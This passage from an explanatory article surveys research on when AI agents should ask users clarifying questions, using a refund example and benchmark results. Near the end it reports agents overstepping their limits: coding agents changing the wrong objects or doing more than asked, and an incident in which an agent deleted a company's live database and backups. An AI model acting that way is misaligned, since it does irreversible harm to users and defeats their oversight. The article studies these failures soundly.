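To interpret the phrase, the agent can still look up how the shop records cancelled payments, how staff handled early renewals in past refunds, and whether there were any early renewals in March. Suppose the export contains 400 suspicious pairs of payments. Of these, 340 are identical payments made minutes apart, which every plausible reading of the phrase covers. Another 45 are early renewals, and 15 are orders that customers placed twice.

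The agent now knows that only 60 pairs depend on what the manager meant. It can ask "Should I also refund the 45 subscriptions that renewed early?" instead of "What do you mean by 'charged twice'?" If March had no early renewals or repeated orders, every interpretation would give the same list, and the agent would not need to ask.

Looking first can also reduce the number of questions an agent needs to ask. In *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou et al., 2025), coding agents questioned a simulated user about incomplete bug reports. Claude Sonnet 4 explored the code first, then asked about what it couldn't find there. It learned about as much from four questions per task as Qwen 3 Coder did from six, some of which Qwen could have answered by reading the code.

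The user also has to know the answer. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) counted a question about an incomplete bug report as answerable if the full report contained the answer. Answerable questions tended to be about behavior a user could see, while the others were often about the software's internal state. They then trained a small model to ask useful, answerable questions. With this model's questions, a coding agent solved about 37% of tasks, the same share as with GPT-5's, but it needed 3.0 questions per task instead of 5.1. Similarly, the shop's manager can say whether an early renewal counts as a double charge, but may not know which code in the payments table marks one.

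### What a question costs

A database query takes about a second every time. A question takes the user's attention and may stop the agent until the user replies, which could take a minute or a weekend. The tenth question of the day probably annoys the user more than the first did.

Researchers have only rough models of the burden of asking the user. Dong and colleagues assign a fixed penalty to each question and say that modeling mental effort remains an open problem. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) apply a penalty only when a message exceeds a word limit, and the penalty rises steadily with length. Neither model includes the time spent waiting for an answer. An agent can reduce this delay by working on steps that don't depend on the answer, such as the March export, which is the same under every reading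 of "charged twice".

### Asking only when the answer is worth the interruption

Dong and colleagues' agent calculates the value of each candidate question before deciding whether to ask one. A language model first estimates how likely each possible user intention is. For each question, it then predicts how likely the user would be to give each answer. The agent adds each simulated answer to the conversation and has the model estimate the intentions again, which shows how well the agent could act after hearing that answer. It averages these results over the possible answers and compares the average with how well it could act now. If the best question's expected gain exceeds the penalty for asking it, the agent asks it and repeats the calculation with the real reply. Otherwise, it acts.

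Suppose the refund agent considers three readings:

| Reading of "charged twice" | Probability |
|---|---|
| Identical payments only | 60% |
| Identical payments and early renewals | 30% |
| Identical payments and repeated orders | 10% |

A correct list is worth $100 and a wrong one is worth nothing. If the agent acts now, it should choose the first reading, which has an expected value of $60.

The agent could first ask whether early renewals count. The user has a 30% chance of answering "yes", which would remove the ambiguity and make the list worth $100. After a "no", the first reading is about 86% likely (0.6/0.7), so the list is worth about $86. The average is 0.3 × $100 + 0.7 × $86 = $90, which is $30 more than without asking. Asking about repeated orders adds only $10, because the answer would probably be "no" and the agent still wouldn't know whether early renewals count.

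If each question costs $20, the agent should ask about renewals. If the user says no, a second question about repeated orders would be worth $14, less than it costs, so the agent should act without asking it. The agent should ask both questions if they cost $10 each, and neither if they cost $40 each.

In a more common design, the agent keeps asking until its confidence passes a threshold. The agent in this example is 60% confident, so with a threshold of 80% it would ask no matter how much a question cost. It would ask even if a correct list were worth only $10, which would make the best question worth only $3.

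Dong and colleagues tested their method with simulated users on four tasks: guessing an animal, diagnosing a disease from a patient's chat, recommending flights, and shopping from a vague request. They tuned the competing methods, including confidence thresholds, separately for each setting. Their method needed no tuning and matched or beat the best of them in 18 of 20 conditions. The table shows the average reward for Gemini 2.5 Flash on a mix of the animal and disease tasks, where a correct diagnosis earned ten times the reward of a correct animal guess.

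| Cost per question | Best tuned alternative | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | 0.00 | −0.96 |

The method did worse than the tuned alternatives at the two highest penalties per question. At a penalty of 0.20, never asking would have done better, so the method must have overestimated the benefit of some questions. Poor probability estimates are a likely cause, since the models' estimates were less well calibrated for diseases than for animals. However, the alternatives used the best of nine settings at each penalty, and an operator can rarely try nine settings every time the penalty changes. The experiments used predefined actions and questions, so they don't test whether an agent can think of the right question itself.

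### Letting the user correct a draft

The calculation so far assumes that the user can't correct the agent after it acts. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' method adds that possibility. Suppose the refund agent can show the manager a draft list before sending any money, and correcting a wrong draft takes $15 worth of the manager's attention. With the probabilities above, the draft is wrong 40% of the time, so corrections take $6 worth of attention on average. A question takes $10 worth every time, so the agent should prepare the draft without asking. Mistakes are harder to correct once the agent has sent the money, so a question before sending is worth far more.

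This relies on the manager noticing that the draft is wrong, which is hard with a bare list of names and amounts. The agent could help by stating its assumption at the top: "I left out 45 subscriptions that renewed early."

In one test, agents completed cooking tasks for simulated users with hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. The method satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences when its prompt included examples of other users' preferences. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. In another test, on ambiguous factual questions, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared conversations that ended with the agent's answer to ones where the user could correct it. With Llama-3.1-8B, only their method needed fewer questions and corrections in total when the user could correct the answer than when the conversation ended with it.

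More reasoning didn't give ordinary agents this judgment. GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions when its reasoning effort was set above low. The researchers suggest that it spent the extra reasoning on composing a better answer rather than on checking whether it had understood the request.

### Separating doubt about the request from doubt about the action

Matsnev's agent states its doubt about the request separately from its confidence in the action. Before it chooses an action, it rates how incomplete the request is from 0 to 1, and it must ask the user if the rating is 0.5 or higher.

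Matsnev found that the agents got better at clarification but did not succeed more often overall. Averaged over five models and five sets of tasks, the success rate fell from 28.6% with one confidence score to 27.0% with two. In some of the failed runs, the agent wrote at length about whether the request was complete and gave little thought to its next action. The drop is small, and three of the five sets had no deliberately vague requests, but the result suggests that asking better questions won't necessarily help an agent complete more tasks.

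The models also used the scale very differently. On the vague shopping requests, GLM-4.7 asked the user a question for about 83% of the incomplete ones, while GPT-5.1 did so for only about 11%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 improved DeepSeek's choices on the household tasks but made GPT-5.1 almost stop asking. An operator would need to test the threshold on each model.

### Training a model to ask informative questions

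Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a separate small model to ask questions on an agent's behalf. After each tool call, this model can ask the user something or stay silent. In training, the researchers knew the user's true goal G, so they could measure how much a question Q and its answer A helped the model predict it from the conversation x:

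reward = (1/L) [log P(G | x, Q, A) − log P(G | x)].

L is the length of the written goal in tokens. The reward is positive if the exchange makes the true goal more likely and zero if the model asks nothing, and it can be negative if the exchange is distracting, so the model learns not to ask when it has no useful question. The simulated user in training gave details only in response to specific questions. With a more forthcoming user, the model would have been rewarded for vague questions.

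They trained the model on retail conversations and tested it with five different agents on new retail tasks and on airline tasks. The agents' average success rate rose from 23.6% without questions to 27.3% with about 1.2 questions per task. When a larger model without this training asked 2.6 questions per task, the rate was slightly below the baseline, at 23.0%. Most of the gain came from the airline tasks, and there were only 50 of them, so its exact size is uncertain. In a separate test that varied the maximum number of questions, success peaked at a moderate number and then leveled off or fell.

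Information about the user's goal isn't always useful for the next decision. Asking why the manager wants the refunds could reveal a lot about the goal without changing any payment. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared their method with two others that use questions to reduce uncertainty. With GPT-5.4-mini, all three were about equally accurate, but the other two needed 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

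Training can also target the decision to ask. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, penalized a model for staying silent on ambiguous queries and for asking about clear ones. On questions about financial tables, their larger model asked for clarification on 87% of the ambiguous queries and 26% of the clear ones. Only about 16% of the queries in this collection were ambiguous, so 1,000 queries would lead to roughly 140 questions about ambiguous queries and 220 about clear ones. About three in five of the model's questions would therefore be unnecessary. An agent that rarely gets vague requests must ask about only a very small share of the clear ones if most of its questions are to be useful.

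### When in the run to ask

A late answer may arrive after the agent has built its work on a wrong assumption. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly answers lose their value. They removed a piece of information from each of 84 tasks, then gave it to the agent after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the actions the agent normally needed. The agents couldn't ask for the information, so the results don't depend on their ability to notice that it was missing.

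The missing information could be the goal (what to deliver), an input (such as which data to use), a constraint or background. Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about the goal loses nearly all its value after the first 10% of a run, while information about inputs stays useful until about halfway. They also report that asking after the midpoint is worse than never asking. The table shows how often an agent solved a task in at least one of three attempts.

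| When the information arrived | Tool use: goal | Tool use: input | Coding: goal | Coding: input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% | 83% | 83% |
| After 10% | 78% | 46% | 86% | 100% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% | 81% | 92% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% | 67% | 79% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% | 81% | 79% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% | 71% | 75% |
| Never | 40% | 33% | 46% | 63% |

The steep loss for goals comes from the tool-use tasks, where the gain over never knowing the goal fell from 38 points at the 10% mark to 10 points at the 30% mark. On the coding tasks, learning the goal near the end still raised success by 25 points. The claim about inputs also holds less well for tool use, where input information that arrived at the 30% or 50% mark raised success by only 3 points.

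There is little evidence that late answers do harm. In the clearest case, an input that arrived at the 90% mark of a tool-use task lowered success by 8 points. That is about two of the 28 combinations of model and task, so it could be chance. On the coding tasks, late information about goals and inputs always helped. A third benchmark, which simulates office work, was so hard for the agents that timing made little visible difference.

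Gulati and colleagues explain the decline with a simple limit. If C(t) is the share of the work done by time t that depends on the missing information, then

value at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t)).

If an answer is worth $100 at the start, it is worth at most $25 once the agent has done three-quarters of the work that depends on it, assuming the agent can't undo that work. The refund agent can rerun its matching in seconds, so the manager's answer keeps most of its value until the agent sends the money, then loses nearly all of it at once. It does no harm for the agent to look briefly at the payments before asking, as long as it doesn't commit to an interpretation in the meantime.

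The same researchers let three models decide whether and when to ask the user questions, in 100 office-work sessions each. The two that asked did so late. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of sessions, and its first question came halfway through on average. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. All three models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

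### Whether agents notice that something is missing

To ask at the right time, an agent has to notice that its instructions are incomplete. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues tested this with 500 bug reports. They gave each agent either the full report or a shortened version without key details, and recorded whether it asked the user anything in its first three turns. In a mild prompt, they told the agent that it could ask if anything was unclear, and in a strong one, that asking was critical to success.

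| Model | Incomplete reports missed, mild prompt | Full reports questioned, mild prompt | Incomplete reports missed, strong prompt | Full reports questioned, strong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |

Only Claude Sonnet 4 responded to the strong prompt as an operator would want, by asking more often when details were missing and less often when they weren't. Llama asked about nearly everything, and Qwen never asked. Qwen was good at programming, so skill at a task doesn't guarantee that an agent will notice when details are missing.

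When the prompt forced them to ask questions, the agents resolved up to 74% more incomplete reports than when they worked without asking. By asking, Claude Sonnet 4 achieved a success rate on incomplete reports that was 89% of its rate on full reports.

Much newer models still perform much worse when requirements are missing. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 tasks built from real freelance software jobs that each paid at least $4,000. The agent could ask a simulated client any number of questions, then had to build the software without further help.

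| Model | No questions | With questions | Complete requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions recovered more than half of the performance lost to missing requirements. GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models tested this way, completing 67% of the tasks. But the instructions told every agent to clarify critical details, so these figures don't measure whether agents notice on their own that they need to ask. The simulated client was also unusually helpful, because another model checked each reply for accuracy and completeness before the agent saw it.

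Even when the client had fully explained a requirement, the agents described it wrongly 3% to 6% of the time. The refund agent could guard against this by restating the manager's answer as a rule and showing two or three payments that the rule includes or excludes.

### What developers tell their models to do

Published guidance from OpenAI and Anthropic treats asking the user as a trade-off. Under the 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, the model was to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the drawbacks of delaying or asking a question. The default is to attempt the task and state any assumptions, unless a wrong assumption would be too harmful or the request is too unclear.

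Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, notes that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on long tasks. It encourages Claude to look for ways to avoid the wait, such as posing a question while continuing to work, or making choices that are easy to see and reverse. It also calls for special caution before destructive actions, since that is when pausing is most likely to be worth the time.

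Under either document, the refund agent could choose a format for its list without asking, but should confirm its reading of "charged twice" before sending money. Real agents don't reliably make this distinction. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five combinations of agent and model, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, on routine tasks such as deleting old branches or rolling back a release. The tasks varied in how clearly the instruction stated the action and its target, and in whether a mistake would stay contained or permanently affect a shared system.

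When the agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or did more than necessary in 56% to 68% of runs. Vague targets were the main cause of changes to the wrong object. Signs that a mistake would have widespread and irreversible effects barely reduced the agents' willingness to act. The overall rate is a poor guide to everyday use, since 31 of the 32 versions of each task were deliberately vague or risky and the researchers had turned off requests for approval. The weak response to high stakes is more worrying, because the developers' guidance most favors pausing when stakes are high.

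Data from ordinary use is scarce. In a February 2026 report on how people use Claude Code, Anthropic found that on the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupted it. This finding doesn't show whether the agent asked about the right things, or how often it should have asked and didn't.

### Too many questions and too few

The argument for asking users less often is that their attention runs out. Anthropic has reported that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts, which Ji and colleagues cite as a sign of pressure to remove such prompts. A high approval rate could mean that nearly all the actions were fine or that users had stopped reading the prompts. Anthropic cited approval fatigue as a reason for building a mode that needs fewer approvals.

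Asking for approval doesn't prevent mistakes if the manager approves requests without reading them. Suppose the refund agent requests approval for 100 actions, one of which would pay the wrong customers, and the manager reads one request in ten. The manager has at most a 10% chance of catching the mistake. If the agent asked about only the five actions that could do the most harm, including the bad payment, and the manager read nine requests in ten, the chance could rise to as much as 90%.

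Users may also supervise an agent by watching it and stepping in when something looks wrong, rather than approving each action. Experienced Claude Code users seem to have moved to this approach. In Anthropic's report, they let it act without individual approvals in more than 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users, and interrupted it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5%. This works for code edits, which a user can reverse, but a manager who steps in after the refunds have gone out is too late to stop them.

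An agent that makes assumptions without telling the user can also cause harm, which the user often learns of only afterward. Ji and colleagues describe a 2026 incident at PocketOS, a company whose software car-rental businesses relied on. An agent was reportedly working on a task meant for a test environment, but nothing in its instructions enforced that limit. It deleted the company's live database and the backups stored with it. The agent could have asked which environment it was allowed to change, and the user could have answered in seconds.

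Two interruptions would probably be enough for the refund job. The agent could look through the payments, then ask about early renewals and repeated orders in one message before it matches anything. Just before sending the money, it could show the manager the total, the rule it used, and a few borderline payments. It could settle any other questions by looking things up or by stating an assumption that the manager can still change.
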